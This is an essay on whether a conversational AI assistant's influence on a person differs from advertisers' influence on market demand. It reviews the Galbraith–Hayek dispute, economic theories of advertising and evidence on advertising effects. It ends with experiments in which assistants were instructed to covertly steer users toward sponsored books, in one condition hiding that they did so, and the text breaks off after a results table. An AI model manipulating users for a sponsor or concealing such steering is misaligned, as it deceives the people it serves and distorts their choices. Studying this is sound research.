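# How one conversational AI's influence on a person differs from producers' influence on market demand

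## What did Galbraith and Hayek dispute about wants created by producers?

Producer influence is everything that sellers do to change what people want or buy. Advertising is its main form, though packaging, product design and a salesperson's advice also count. Economists have long known that it works at least some of the time, and most have tolerated it, often because no single producer decides what any particular consumer wants. Sellers promote different things, and buyers also listen to their friends.

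Conversational AI introduces a different kind of influence. An assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI that a person consults in private conversation, and its provider is the company that trains or runs it. The provider isn't necessarily the company that sells what the assistant recommends.

In an ordinary week, someone who wants running shoes might pass a billboard for one brand, see a famous runner wearing another, read a review recommending a third, and hear from a colleague that the third brand gave her blisters. The advertisers address thousands of people at once and contradict one another. If the same person instead asks an assistant, mentioning a sore knee, a budget and two short runs a week, the assistant names one shoe and gives reasons. When the person objects that the shoe is ugly, the assistant answers that too. Its advice may be excellent, and better than anything on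 the billboard, but the person now hears from one source, which can reply to them, instead of many.

Whether that should worry anyone depends partly on why economists stopped worrying about the billboard. Much of the reasoning appears in a short dispute between the economists John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek about whether the wants that producers create can justify producing things to satisfy them.

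### Consumer sovereignty

The dispute was over consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers' own choices should decide what an economy produces and be the standard for judging the result. *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought* (Fellner and Spash, 2014) traces the term to a 1936 book by the economist William Hutt, though Adam Smith had already treated consumption as the whole purpose of production. Hutt compared spending money to casting votes. A weakness of the comparison is that rich people have far more votes than poor people, and Hutt wanted progressive income taxes, heavy inheritance taxes and public education to reduce this inequality.

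According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, Hutt defended consumer sovereignty mainly out of concern for who holds power in a free society, and paid only passing attention to consumers' welfare. Hutt also doubted that people know their own best interests, and thought that they pick up most of their tastes from outside. His version of the principle can therefore hold even if advertisers shape tastes. Their influence is a bigger problem for the version that many later economists adopted, which treats what people choose as evidence of what makes them better off.

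The term also has two easily confused uses, which the encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty* labels descriptive and normative. The descriptive claim is that consumers direct production, and the normative claim is that they should. Galbraith attacked both, in two different books.

### Galbraith's argument of 1958

In *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) asked why a country as rich as the United States still treated more production as an urgent goal. Americans had expensive television sets and clean houses but poor schools and filthy streets, and Galbraith thought economic theory was helping to sustain this imbalance.

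On its face, the theory should have led to the opposite conclusion. Economists hold that each additional unit of a good brings less satisfaction than the one before (diminishing marginal utility). An extra loaf matters much more to a hungry household than to a well-fed one. People presumably buy the most important things first, so the richer a society becomes, the less each addition to its output should matter.

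Galbraith describes two ways economists escaped this conclusion. First, they argued that new kinds of goods keep arriving, and nobody can show that the first unit of a new good satisfies less than the first unit of an old one did. Second, they declined to compare one person's satisfactions at different times. They reasoned that someone who once gained a roof that did not leak has become a different person by the time they gain cable television, so the two gains have no common scale. Galbraith thought this defied common sense but admitted he could not disprove it.

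So he went after a different assumption, that wants originate with the consumer. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The case for more production rests on the urgency of the wants that it satisfies.
2. Wants can support that case only if people would have them without the production. They must be, in Galbraith's phrase, "original with" the person who has them.
3. A substantial part of production creates the wants that it satisfies. It does so passively, because one household's purchase becomes its neighbour's wish, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship.
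4. The urgency of those wants therefore cannot justify the production that created them.

Galbraith called this dependence of wants on the process that satisfies them the dependence effect.

Galbraith objected to production creating the wants it then satisfies, whether or not those wants are strange or frivolous. He imagines a man who wakes each morning to demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, or chamber pots. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to find him the shirts. But if the man bred the demons himself, and every shirt stirs them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needs more shirts or fewer demons. Econlib notes that many readers missed this point and liked the book as an attack on conspicuous consumption.

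Galbraith drew two conclusions, one stronger than the other, from the claim that producers create the wants they satisfy. The weaker one is that people may be no better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one, since the extra goods may only satisfy extra wants. The stronger one is that goods nobody would want without advertising have zero utility apart from it. This second conclusion is less impressive than it sounds, because any good gives no satisfaction to people who do not yet want it, and this does not show how much satisfaction it gives them once they do.

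Galbraith also had a supporting argument that does not depend on the circle. Hungry people do not need advertising to tell them about food, he reasoned, and a want that appears only after an expensive campaign cannot be very pressing. A later edition of the book puts total advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, but acknowledges that some of it did not go toward creating wants.

### Hayek's reply of 1961

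Hayek, an economist best known for his criticism of socialism, answered in a three-page essay, "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'", reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He thought Galbraith's whole book rested on the dependence effect, and he raised three separate objections to the idea.

**Learned wants can matter.** Hayek granted that people would not want most of what they want if others did not produce it. Innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and people learn their other wants from the society around them. But Hayek argued that if wants were unimportant because they were learned, all of human culture would be unimportant, which he considered absurd.

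Hayek's main example is literature. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ producers of literature to do it. On Galbraith's reasoning, these producers would be creating the want, and the resulting taste would have no value.

Hayek's objection seems decisive against the bold conclusion that satisfying a want is worthless if a producer created it. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* gives a more recent example, recalling Jobs's remark that people often don't know what they want until someone shows it to them. Nobody wanted an iPad before Apple made one, but it would be odd to infer that its owners gain nothing from it.

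The modest conclusion holds up better. Galbraith could accept Hayek's point about Trollope and still insist that the mere existence of a created want is not evidence that satisfying it makes people better off. Some further criterion has to distinguish a taste for Trollope from a craving the buyer would be glad to lose. Hayek does not offer one, but he did not need one to refute the inference he was addressing.

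Hayek also objected to Galbraith's description of wants as "dependent on" production, or as its "fruits". He thought these expressions suggested, without plainly stating, that producers determine wants, which he argued is false. In his account, people who have not yet formed firm habits find out what they want by looking at their neighbours and at shop displays, catalogues and advertisements, and then choosing what they like best. Producers supply part of that environment, but it does not follow that "particular producers can deliberately determine the wants of particular consumers."

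Every producer would like to create wants, but how far any of them succeeds depends on what the others do and on many influences unrelated to producers. Producers don't coordinate their efforts, and each consumer still chooses among their offers.

Finally, Hayek imagined a case without this rivalry, where each consumer felt pressure from only one producer. He thought the harm would soon disappear even then, because the example of fellow consumers is much more powerful than the producer's pressure.

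This is the least developed part of Hayek's essay. He gives it a few sentences and no evidence, and other people's example can spread a producer's influence as well as correct it. Hayek himself says that once producers have swayed some consumers, those consumers' example influences the rest. Other people's example can correct a producer's influence only if at least some of them chose differently or came to regret their choice, and the consumer can see this. Galbraith had listed imitation of the neighbours among the ways production creates wants, so both men relied on the fact that people imitate each other. Galbraith was asking whether imitation increases wanting in general, while Hayek was asking whether it stops one producer from determining what consumers want, and the answer to both questions could be yes.

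### Influencing a want and determining it

In his reply, Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. But he added that Galbraith had nowhere made this credible, and could hardly have done so, because it is not true.

Hayek's concession is a little puzzling. He does not explain why it should matter that one producer did all the teaching if learned wants can be as important as any others. A plausible reason is that a purchase normally carries some information about the buyer. When many influences act on a runner and the runner picks one shoe from a dozen, we learn something about what suits that runner. If one producer could fix the choice in advance, we would learn only what the producer wanted to sell, and the purchase would be no use as a standard for judging production.

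The concession means that a large part of Hayek's defence depends on facts about how markets worked when he wrote. His point about literature is a logical one and would hold for any persuader, including an assistant that gives someone a lasting love of trail running. But his claims about rivals and fellow consumers depend on countervailing voices, meaning rival sellers, reviewers, friends and other sources that compete with or contradict a given influence, and on those voices reaching the consumer in time to make a difference. Hayek did not measure any of this but took it to be obvious, as it may well have been for cigarettes and detergents in 1961.

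Much therefore depends on the word "determine", which Hayek never defines. His phrasing suggests at least that the producer deliberately chooses the outcome for a particular person, and that the outcome comes about more or less regardless of what rivals and acquaintances do. One way to test for this is to ask whether the person's choice would change if the persuader promoted something else, such as whether this runner would switch from a road shoe to a trail shoe if the company changed its campaign to promote the trail shoe.

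Suppose that 10 of every 100 runners would buy a certain shoe anyway, and that a campaign raises this to 12. The company has influenced demand, perhaps very profitably, but 88 runners still bought something else or nothing, and the company could not have predicted which two it would persuade. Now suppose that 90 of every 100 runners would buy whichever shoe a single adviser named. The adviser does more than influence the choice and is close to determining it, even though all the runners feel that they are choosing freely and any of them could refuse.

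Most real cases will fall between these two, and Hayek gives no threshold. "Some validity" is probably best read as a matter of degree. The closer one source comes to settling what a person wants, the weaker Hayek's reply is as a defense of that source. But many people following the same advice would not be enough to show harm. Ninety runners might follow the adviser because the adviser is right about shoes and would recommend a different shoe only if it were better. Galbraith's worry applies when the persuader can choose the outcome for its own reasons and the buyer follows anyway.

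### Galbraith's restatement of 1967

Galbraith (1967) returned to the subject in *The New Industrial State* with a theory of why large firms need to manage demand. He does not mention Hayek in the chapters that set out this theory, but it is directly relevant to Hayek's claim about rivals.

Galbraith used the term "accepted sequence" for the textbook view that instructions flow from the consumer to the market to the producer. He thought that large corporations had partly reversed this sequence. Making cars takes a great deal of capital and years of preparation, so a carmaker has to plan. It controls its prices, but that is little use if the public may not buy at those prices, so it also tries to influence what the public wants through advertising and product design. Galbraith called this the "revised sequence". He thought that it existed alongside the accepted one and that consumers could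 still refuse to buy.

Galbraith argues that competition between firms does not cancel their influence on wants. Each firm builds up loyal customers. When its sales slip, it changes its advertising, design or product until sales recover, and its rivals then respond in the same way. This leads to a rough equilibrium in which firms that can afford these efforts keep a fairly reliable share of the market, and those that cannot, such as the carmakers Packard and Studebaker, disappear. The firms' combined advertising also keeps up the public's interest in buying goods. Galbraith adds that even a carmaker with no competitors would have to manage demand, because people might otherwise travel by other means or spend their money on something else.

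That last case supports Hayek as much as Galbraith. It shows that firms have reasons to advertise besides rivalry with similar firms, but also that even a monopolist must compete with other things people might want.

Critics often cited the Edsel, a heavily promoted Ford car that the public declined to buy, as a counterexample. Galbraith answered that the Edsel was famous because such failures were rare, and that imperfect control can still be important. This is a fair reply, but his evidence that demand management generally succeeds consists mostly of examples. He cites a study that found higher profits in industries that advertise heavily, then says that his argument does not need the finding and that other economists assess the relationship differently.

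Galbraith's restatement answers Hayek's point about rival producers at the level of a whole industry. Hayek had shown that competing producers prevent any one of them from dictating to consumers. Galbraith replied, in effect, that they can still push consumers as a group towards more cars and more detergent, and nothing in Hayek's essay rules this out. Galbraith says much less about the value of learned wants. He mostly replaces his claim that created wants are not urgent with the claim that consumers do not have the power economists credit them with. If persuasion can move a person's spending from housing to cars, then the pattern of spending reflects the strength of the sales campaigns as well as the person's own satisfactions. Chirat (2020), in *A reappraisal of Galbraith's challenge to Consumer Sovereignty*, takes this to contradict the logic of welfare economics, which evaluates economic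 outcomes by their effect on people's well-being.

Hayek denied that particular producers determine the wants of particular consumers, and by 1967 Galbraith had conceded the point. Galbraith wrote that the management of demand "works not on the individual but on the mass", and that anyone with enough determination can opt out of it. Firms do not mind, because too few people opt out.

Their agreement here partly reflected the media of the time. Galbraith thought that large firms depended on television because it reached everyone and held attention without effort. A firm cannot use a television advertisement to find out why one viewer remains unconvinced and then try again. Chirat (2024) argues in *Consumer Sovereignty in the Digital Society* that online behavioural advertising, which selects messages based on a person's online activity, already strengthens both the dependence effect and the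 revised sequence. A conversation with an assistant differs even more from the mass advertising Galbraith had in mind, because the runner who finds the shoe ugly can say so and get an answer.

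## Why do economists tolerate producers' influence on demand?

Before Galbraith and Hayek disagreed about created wants, economists had argued for decades about the narrower question of why buyers respond to advertising at all. Nineteenth-century theory gave buyers no reason to respond, because under perfect competition they already know what they like, what everything costs and how good it is. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, sorts later explanations into three views, which hold that advertising persuades buyers, informs them, or adds to what they enjoy about the product. An economist's choice among these views largely determines whether they expect a campaign to raise prices and whether they think buyers gain from it.

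### Advertising as persuasion

Most economists who wrote about advertising in the first half of the twentieth century thought it changed people's tastes. Joan Robinson, Dorothea Braithwaite and Nicholas Kaldor developed this view, and Galbraith belongs with them. A campaign attaches buyers to one brand, even if the brand hardly differs from others. These buyers will accept a higher price before they switch (in economists' terms, their demand is less elastic), so the firm charges more. Newcomers then have to spend heavily to win them over, which protects the established firms.

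On this view, advertising could still lower prices, because a firm that sells more may produce more cheaply. But Braithwaite showed in 1928 that, judged by the tastes they had before the campaign, buyers gain only if the price falls, and a small fall may not be enough. Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman later formalised this way of judging advertising.

William Comanor and Thomas Wilson found some support for the persuasive view in 41 American consumer-goods industries, where heavier advertising went with higher profits. But the causation could run the other way, since a firm that makes a large profit on each sale has more reason to advertise.

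### Advertising as information

In the 1960s, economists associated with the University of Chicago took a much more favorable view of advertising. George Stigler pointed out that buyers need time to find out who sells what and at what price. Shops can charge different prices for the same shoe because many runners never discover the cheaper shop. An advertisement saves them the search. Buyers who know the alternatives leave more readily when a price rises, so on this view advertising makes demand more elastic and pushes prices down. It also lets a new firm tell buyers it exists.

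Lester Telser tested the two views against each other in 1964. He reasoned that if advertising protects established firms, a few firms should dominate the industries that advertise most, and market shares there should be stable. Across 42 consumer-goods industries, he found only a very weak link between advertising and domination by a few firms. In food, soap and cosmetics, market shares were less stable where firms advertised more. Comanor and Wilson objected that profits measure market power better than the number of large firms does.

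Many advertisements contain hardly any information, but Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that even these inform buyers indirectly. People can judge the quality of a yoghurt, for example, only by eating it. A campaign persuades many people to buy one pot, but they will buy a second only if the yoghurt is good. Advertising is therefore more profitable for the maker of a good yoghurt, who will advertise more, so heavy advertising becomes a sign of quality whatever the advertisements contain. Buyers don't need to work this out, because they will tend to get the better yoghurt if they buy what they see advertised.

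Nelson's argument holds only if the maker of the better product profits more from a first sale. Richard Schmalensee pointed out that a bad yoghurt may be cheaper to make, in which case its maker could gain more from the campaign. Driver, in *Advertising's Elusive Economic Rationale*, adds that the later mathematical versions cover only new products, while well-known brands keep advertising to people who have eaten them for years. Consumers don't seem to believe the signal. In one survey that Driver cites, 21% agreed that advertised brands are better on average, 24% disagreed, and the rest were neutral.

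### Advertising as part of the product

Stigler returned to the subject in 1977 with Gary Becker, and they proposed that advertising need not change tastes even when it conveys no facts. In their account, people don't want running shoes for their own sake. They want things that shoes help to produce, such as prestige. In the simplest version, as Bagwell sets it out,

Z = g(A) × X

where X is the number of pairs bought, A is the amount of advertising, g(A) is the prestige that each pair yields at that level of advertising, and Z is the total prestige.

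Suppose a pair of shoes costs $100 and yields one unit of prestige. A campaign with a famous runner raises the prestige to 1.25 units. People want prestige as much as before, but a unit now costs $80, so they buy more shoes. If the firm then raises its price to $125, a unit costs $100 again and the buyer is no better off than before the campaign. Whether buyers gain depends on how much of the added value the firm takes back by raising the price.

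I think the weak point is what counts as value. Stigler and Becker allowed that the household may believe in the extra benefit "correctly or incorrectly". A runner who wrongly thinks a shoe protects her knee has not gained the benefit counted in the equation.

In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) treated advertisements as things that people consume alongside the product. An advertisement can make people want the product more whether or not they enjoy the advertisement. People would pay to see advertisements they enjoy, but they have to be compensated for watching ones they dislike, for example with free television programmes. They concluded that firms could supply too much advertising or too little. For example, a monopolist supplies too little if people enjoy the advertising and more of it would not raise the product's price, because the firm cannot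 charge its customers for everything they gain.

Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, accepts their test and concludes that most advertising is a "bad", because people generally have to be compensated for sitting through it. Quiggin adds that an advertisement can raise demand for a new pair of shoes by making people discontented with the pair they own. Becker and Murphy can answer that viewers accept the advertisements when they choose the programme, but that answer doesn't apply to someone who dislikes an advertisement on a passing bus.

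### The separate grounds for tolerance

Bagwell finds strong evidence that none of the three views holds in every setting. An economist who tolerates advertising therefore doesn't have to pick one, and most defences combine several reasons. These reasons are worth separating because each depends on different facts.

| Ground for tolerance | Factual condition on which it depends |
|---|---|
| No producer decides what a buyer wants | Several independent sources reach the same buyer, and none can settle the choice regardless of the others |
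| Advertising informs | Buyers learn something true and useful that they would otherwise have missed or found only at greater cost |
| Advertising adds value to the product | Buyers value the product more with its advertising than without it, and a false belief is not the reason |
| Its effects are small | A campaign changes few purchases, and the change soon fades |
| Rivals answer one another | Competitors can reach the same buyer with similar force, and they push in different directions |
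| Buyers learn from experience and stop buying what disappoints | Buyers can judge the product once they have used it, will face the same choice again, and can switch |
| Buyers know that sellers are partial | Buyers recognise that the message comes from someone with an interest in the sale, and discount it enough |
| Regulation of taste would be worse | Officials would make worse mistakes than buyers do, and no remedy exists that avoids judging tastes |

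These reasons can't all hold at full strength. If advertising barely affects what people buy, it can't be informing them of much. The claim that rivals counter one another's advertising raises a similar problem. Jean-Jacques Lambin studied 107 brands in eight Western European countries and found that firms often met a rival's campaign with more advertising of their own, so the effects on sales tended to cancel. This eases the worry that one firm will capture the buyer, but it also means that the firms spent a great deal of money to keep roughly the sales they already had.

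Hayek's point that no producer decides what buyers want is independent of the point that rivals answer each other's campaigns. A firm may sway only a few buyers even if its competitors do nothing. Rivals who answer every campaign may still push buyers as a group towards more of everything, as Galbraith argued.

The argument that buyers learn from experience has the most psychological evidence behind it. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, argues that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake and when they have had practice. John List found that experienced traders of sports cards behaved more as standard economic theory predicts. Alan Sorensen found that patients shop around more for a drug they will take regularly. This evidence supports tolerating producers' influence on demand for yoghurt much better than for mortgages, which most people choose only a few times and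 can't judge for years. But Braithwaite doubted that even buyers of everyday goods always notice quality, and thought they might stay with an inferior brand for a long time.

One of Glaeser's own examples suggests that we can't count on high stakes to make buyers more independent when a choice is difficult. In a well-known type of experiment, people give a wrong answer to a simple question because others in the room have just given it. Robert Baron and colleagues found that raising the stakes halved this conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The increase may be sensible, since someone who can't work out the answer has good reason to rely on other people.

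Defenders of advertising also argue that buyers have persuasion knowledge, an understanding of persuaders' motives and tactics that lets them discount a message. IEA's *'Advertising in a Free Society' revisited*, from a British free-market think tank, maintains that people learn to treat advertising sceptically from a very young age. Driver cites a British survey in which 20% of people trusted the advertising industry, compared with 29% for banks shortly after the financial crisis. But general distrust of advertising isn't enough for shoppers to know which claims to ignore. In another British inquiry, around a third of respondents said price advertising had led them to stop looking for the best price or to buy an inferior product.

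### Would regulation be worse?

The last ground in the table can hold even if all the others fail. Someone can accept that advertising misleads people and still oppose any intervention if officials would do more damage by stepping in.

Coase's *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974) is often cited in support of this position, though his argument is mainly about consistency. He noticed that people who trusted the public to choose between political doctrines didn't trust it to choose between foods. Governments could restrict an opinion in an advertisement but not the same opinion in a book. Coase thought that regulators in both markets usually mean well but are often incompetent and open to pressure from special interests, so anyone who distrusts them to regulate ideas should also distrust them to regulate goods.

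Coase acknowledged that the argument works equally well in reverse. If regulators are as capable as people assume when the subject is soap, they should do more to regulate ideas. He also thought that tastes could be judged. Driver quotes a 1977 article in which Coase proposed judging advertising by whether it tends to produce good people and a good society. Coase thought its emphasis on convenience, cleanliness and beauty was probably a good influence.

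Glaeser gives a more direct reason to expect worse decisions from officials. Take a product with benefit B to the buyer and a true long-run cost of C + ε, which is larger than B, so the buyer would be better off without it. Before investigating, the buyer thinks that the cost is equally likely to be C + ε or C − ε. Learning the truth saves the buyer a loss of C + ε − B if the cost turns out to be high, and saves nothing if it is low. If P is the probability of learning the truth and K(P) is the cost of reaching that probability, the buyer keeps investigating until

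K′(P) = ½(C + ε − B).

An official who decides on the buyer's behalf faces the same problem but gives the buyer's welfare a smaller weight β, so the right-hand side becomes ½β(C + ε − B) and the official stops sooner. If the possible loss is $1,000, certainty is worth $500 to the buyer but only $100 to an official who cares one fifth as much. It is worth $25 to a voter with a 5% chance of deciding the election, which is far higher than is realistic.

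Glaeser's other main argument is about the cost of persuasion. A firm that wants a million people to use its product can persuade all of them or the one official who decides for them. Persuading the official presumably costs less, so firms will spread more error among officials than among consumers. Glaeser points out that Pfizer spent $2.96 billion on advertising in a single year, while the whole American health sector spent $209 million on lobbying in 2000. He admits that these figures measure spending, not the cost of changing a mind.

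Both arguments have weaknesses that matter here, and Glaeser calls his own examples "far from definitive". An official can investigate a product once for a million people, which Glaeser concedes could be a real advantage, and this may outweigh the official's weaker motive. The argument about persuasion costs holds only while persuading a million buyers costs far more than persuading one official. If the cost of each extra conversation fell close to zero, buyers would lose most of that protection.

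Economists have also doubted that officials could find a standard for judging tastes. According to Reason's *Advertising and Society*, Harold Demsetz asked why newly persuaded tastes should be inferior to older ones that people also acquired through persuasion. Not every remedy has to answer this question. Posner (2016) argues in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation* that governments should restrict manipulation on ordinary efficiency grounds, much as they restrict fraud. The manipulator takes something from the victim without quite lying or using force. Posner would leave harmless manipulation alone, and he recognises that manipulation is often difficult to prove.

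### Economists who reject the defence

Kaldor argued that advertising is wasteful, which challenges the claims that it informs buyers and that rivals answer one another. Buyers pay for a product, such as shoes, and its advertising in a single price, so they can't show how much advertising they want. Sellers choose the amount by its effect on their sales. Kaldor granted that some advertising informs people, but the information comes from an interested party, and he thought buyers were getting a little of it at great expense. He also expected rivalry to become lopsided. The larger firm can afford more advertising, gains sales, and can then afford even more, until only a few large firms are left, matching one another's campaigns.

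This last prediction has limited support. Bagwell finds no strong evidence that advertising consistently creates brand loyalty or stabilises market shares, and Kaldor accepted that larger firms might produce more cheaply. Telser answered the point about the single price by arguing that selling advertisements separately could cost more than it was worth. The charge of waste is harder to dismiss, and it is strongest where rival campaigns cancel each other out.

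Woodcock, in *The Obsolescence of Advertising in the Information Age*, takes the attack on information further, arguing that most advertising now only persuades because consumers can look up almost anything about a product online. Mobile Dev Memo's *The Prosperous Society*, a podcast series released in July 2026, gives roughly the opposite account. Nobody can browse hundreds of millions of products, so personalised advertising has become the way people with unusual tastes find goods that suit them. This seems right but incomplete. The series also explains that the system ranks advertisements by multiplying each advertiser's bid by the chance of a sale, so the product it shows may not be the one that suits the buyer best.

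Nobel laureates George Akerlof and Robert Shiller think that competition is part of the problem. Their book *Phishing for Phools* defines "phishing" as getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interest and not their own. In an IMF (2015) interview, Akerlof explained that economists assume somebody will take any opportunity for unusual profit. By that reasoning, if people have a weakness that a business can profit from, some business will exploit it, and a seller who holds back will lose out to one who doesn't.

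This is a stronger objection than Kaldor's to the argument from competition between producers. Hayek described competing producers as pulling the buyer in different directions, but producers who have all discovered that people can't resist the smell of warm cinnamon rolls pull the same way, even though none of them decides which roll the customer buys.

Akerlof's best example is a group of trusted advisers, the credit rating agencies. They spent almost a century building a reputation for accuracy, while the banks that sought their ratings wanted accurate ones. As finance became more competitive, agencies that gave low ratings began to lose business. Investors still relied on the ratings, and the agencies overrated mortgage securities until the crash of 2008. Competition made the advice worse because the agencies were competing for business from the sellers of the securities, while the buyers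 depended on the advice.

Econlib's *Phools and Their Money* replies that Akerlof and Shiller in effect assume that sellers respond to every weakness in buyers, while buyers never learn. That is a fair objection to the idea that exploitation is inevitable, and the question is again whether buyers learn. People who buy rolls can, at least if they want to, but those who bought the mortgage securities learned suddenly and too late.

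*Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999), by the law professors Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, is aimed at economic analysis. It starts from evidence that people depart from rational choice in predictable ways and can't easily train themselves out of it. Other scholars had treated these biases as fixed facts that a regulator could take into account, for example by writing a more vivid safety warning. Hanson and Kysar replied that a manufacturer can use the same research, and will use its advertising, promotions, prices and warning labels to make its product seem less risky than it is. Nobody at the company needs to know any psychology, because the sales methods that work will survive.

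Hanson and Kysar called this market manipulation. If they are right, experience protects buyers less than Nelson or Glaeser supposed, and knowing that the seller is partial doesn't help much against a bias that people can't unlearn. They also expected one party's control over the setting of a sale to influence outcomes heavily and perhaps determine them, which Hayek had denied. Their companion article collects evidence from supermarkets, petrol stations and above all the cigarette industry. Glaeser's evidence on incentives and practice is the natural reply, and both sides are probably right about different products. Cigarettes are close to a worst case, because the harm takes decades to appear and smokers find it hard to stop.

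Hanson and Kysar (2000) favoured enterprise liability as the remedy, under which manufacturers pay for the injuries their products cause even if nobody proves they were at fault. This would weaken the argument that regulation must be worse, because no official has to decide what people ought to want. A company that played down a danger would pay for it later. But this works only where manipulation ends in an injury that a court can value in money, and a runner who bought the wrong shoe has nothing to sue over. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, observes that academics cite the idea of market manipulation widely but that it has had only a modest effect on consumer protection law.

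## How much do advertisements move buyers, and how much can one assistant?

The claim that producers' influence changes few purchases is the easiest reason for tolerating it to test, but testing it well is hard because firms advertise most where and when they expect to sell most. For example, sunscreen advertisements and sunscreen sales both rise in June, so anyone who simply compares the two will mistake the effect of the weather for the effect of the advertisements.

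### Television and search advertising

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, worked around this problem for 288 brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks. They matched weekly sales in 12,671 American stores from 2010 to 2014 with records of the television advertising in each area. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of television time well in advance, often in bulk, and later have to choose from whatever slots remain, so the exact week and area in which an advertisement airs is partly accidental. They used this accidental variation as a rough substitute for an experiment, after allowing for differences between stores, seasons, national trends, prices and rivals' advertising.

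Their basic model is

log(Q) = β log(1 + A) + α log(p) + controls

where Q is the quantity that a store sells in a week, p is the price, and A is the brand's accumulated advertising. This week's advertising counts in full towards A, last week's counts at 90%, the week before's at 81%, and so on back for a year. The number of interest is β, which is roughly the advertising elasticity, or the percentage by which sales eventually rise when advertising rises by 1%.

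The median elasticity was 0.014, which means that a brand at the median would sell about 1% more if it doubled its advertising. The mean was 0.023. The estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero for two thirds of the brands, clearly positive for about a quarter, and clearly negative for 7%. Shapiro and colleagues also compared stores on either side of the borders between television markets, where neighbours see different amounts of advertising, and got almost the same results.

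Earlier reviews of published studies put the average advertising elasticity above 0.15, perhaps partly because studies of campaigns that worked were more likely to be published. Randomised experiments from the 1980s, in which different households saw different amounts of advertising, gave an average of 0.05 for established products.

Effects this small rarely pay for the advertising. For a brand with the median annual sales of $341 million and the median television budget of $10.5 million, another 1% of advertising costs $105,000. At an elasticity of 0.014, it brings in about $48,000 of extra sales, of which about $14,000 is profit if the manufacturer's margin is 30%. Shapiro and colleagues estimated the return for each brand separately and found that, at this margin, the median brand lost about 88 cents of every dollar it spent on an average week's advertising. More than 80% of brands lost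 money on that advertising. Only a third did better with their whole advertising schedule than they would have with no television advertising, though these estimates are very uncertain.

Shapiro and colleagues suggest that firms may keep spending too much on advertising because some managers fear for their careers if their advertising turns out to be unprofitable, and others believe inflated estimates of what it achieves. After talking with managers, they think both happen. If so, the $256 billion that American firms spent on advertising in 2019 is weak evidence that advertising controls what people buy.

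Online advertising allows cleaner experiments, because a firm can switch it off in some places and see what happens to sales. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran large field experiments on eBay's paid search advertisements. The returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested, and advertisements shown to people who searched for a brand name had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who types "eBay shoes" into a search engine is probably going to visit eBay anyway, so a company that counts clicks will credit the advertisement with a sale that would have happened without it.

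This is good evidence that ordinary advertising for established brands changes few purchases. The television estimates hold the main rivals' advertising fixed, so the small effects are not just the result of competitors responding at the same time. But Shapiro and colleagues did not study new products, which might gain more from advertising.

Their method is also a poor test of Galbraith's later claim that firms' combined advertising keeps up the public's interest in buying goods. They compared weeks and places that had more or less advertising for one brand. If decades of advertising had made the whole country keener on soft drinks, sales would have risen in every store, and the comparison would not have detected it.

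### Choosing a book with an assistant

Research on assistants as salespeople is recent. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Britain chatted with a shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels and then chose the one they would want to buy. The assistant ran on GPT-4, a leading model at the time, with instructions to subtly favour one novel without lying about either.

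One participant liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant admitted that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy, then suggested that the more realistic *Norwegian Wood* might make a refreshing change. The participant said it wasn't their usual kind of book but they would be interested in trying it.

Werner and colleagues estimated that about 36% of participants would have chosen the other novel if the assistant had promoted it instead. About 61% noticed that the assistant was steering them, and it still influenced their choices. But the study involved no purchases, used two deliberately similar novels, and had no group that talked to a neutral assistant.

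In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made the task much more like online shopping. They recruited 2,012 American eBook readers, who browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40 and each chose one to receive. For each reader, they randomly designated a fifth of the titles on display as sponsored, so the sponsored titles suited that reader as well as the others did, on average. A reader who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored title about 20% of the time.

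The researchers compared five conditions:

- **Search placement.** Readers used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored titles at the top of each page without saying so.
- **Chat placement.** Readers talked to an assistant that showed them five titles per search, with the sponsored one first, and described all of them neutrally.
- **Chat persuasion.** The assistant looked the same but had instructions to persuade readers to choose sponsored titles.
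- **Persuasion with disclosure.** The assistant had the same instructions, but readers saw a warning that it would promote some titles, and those titles carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The assistant had instructions to promote sponsored titles and to hide that it was doing so.

Readers who chatted used one of five models that were then among the most capable: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers found no significant differences between the models within any condition.

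| Condition | Chose a sponsored title | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in keeping after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
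| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

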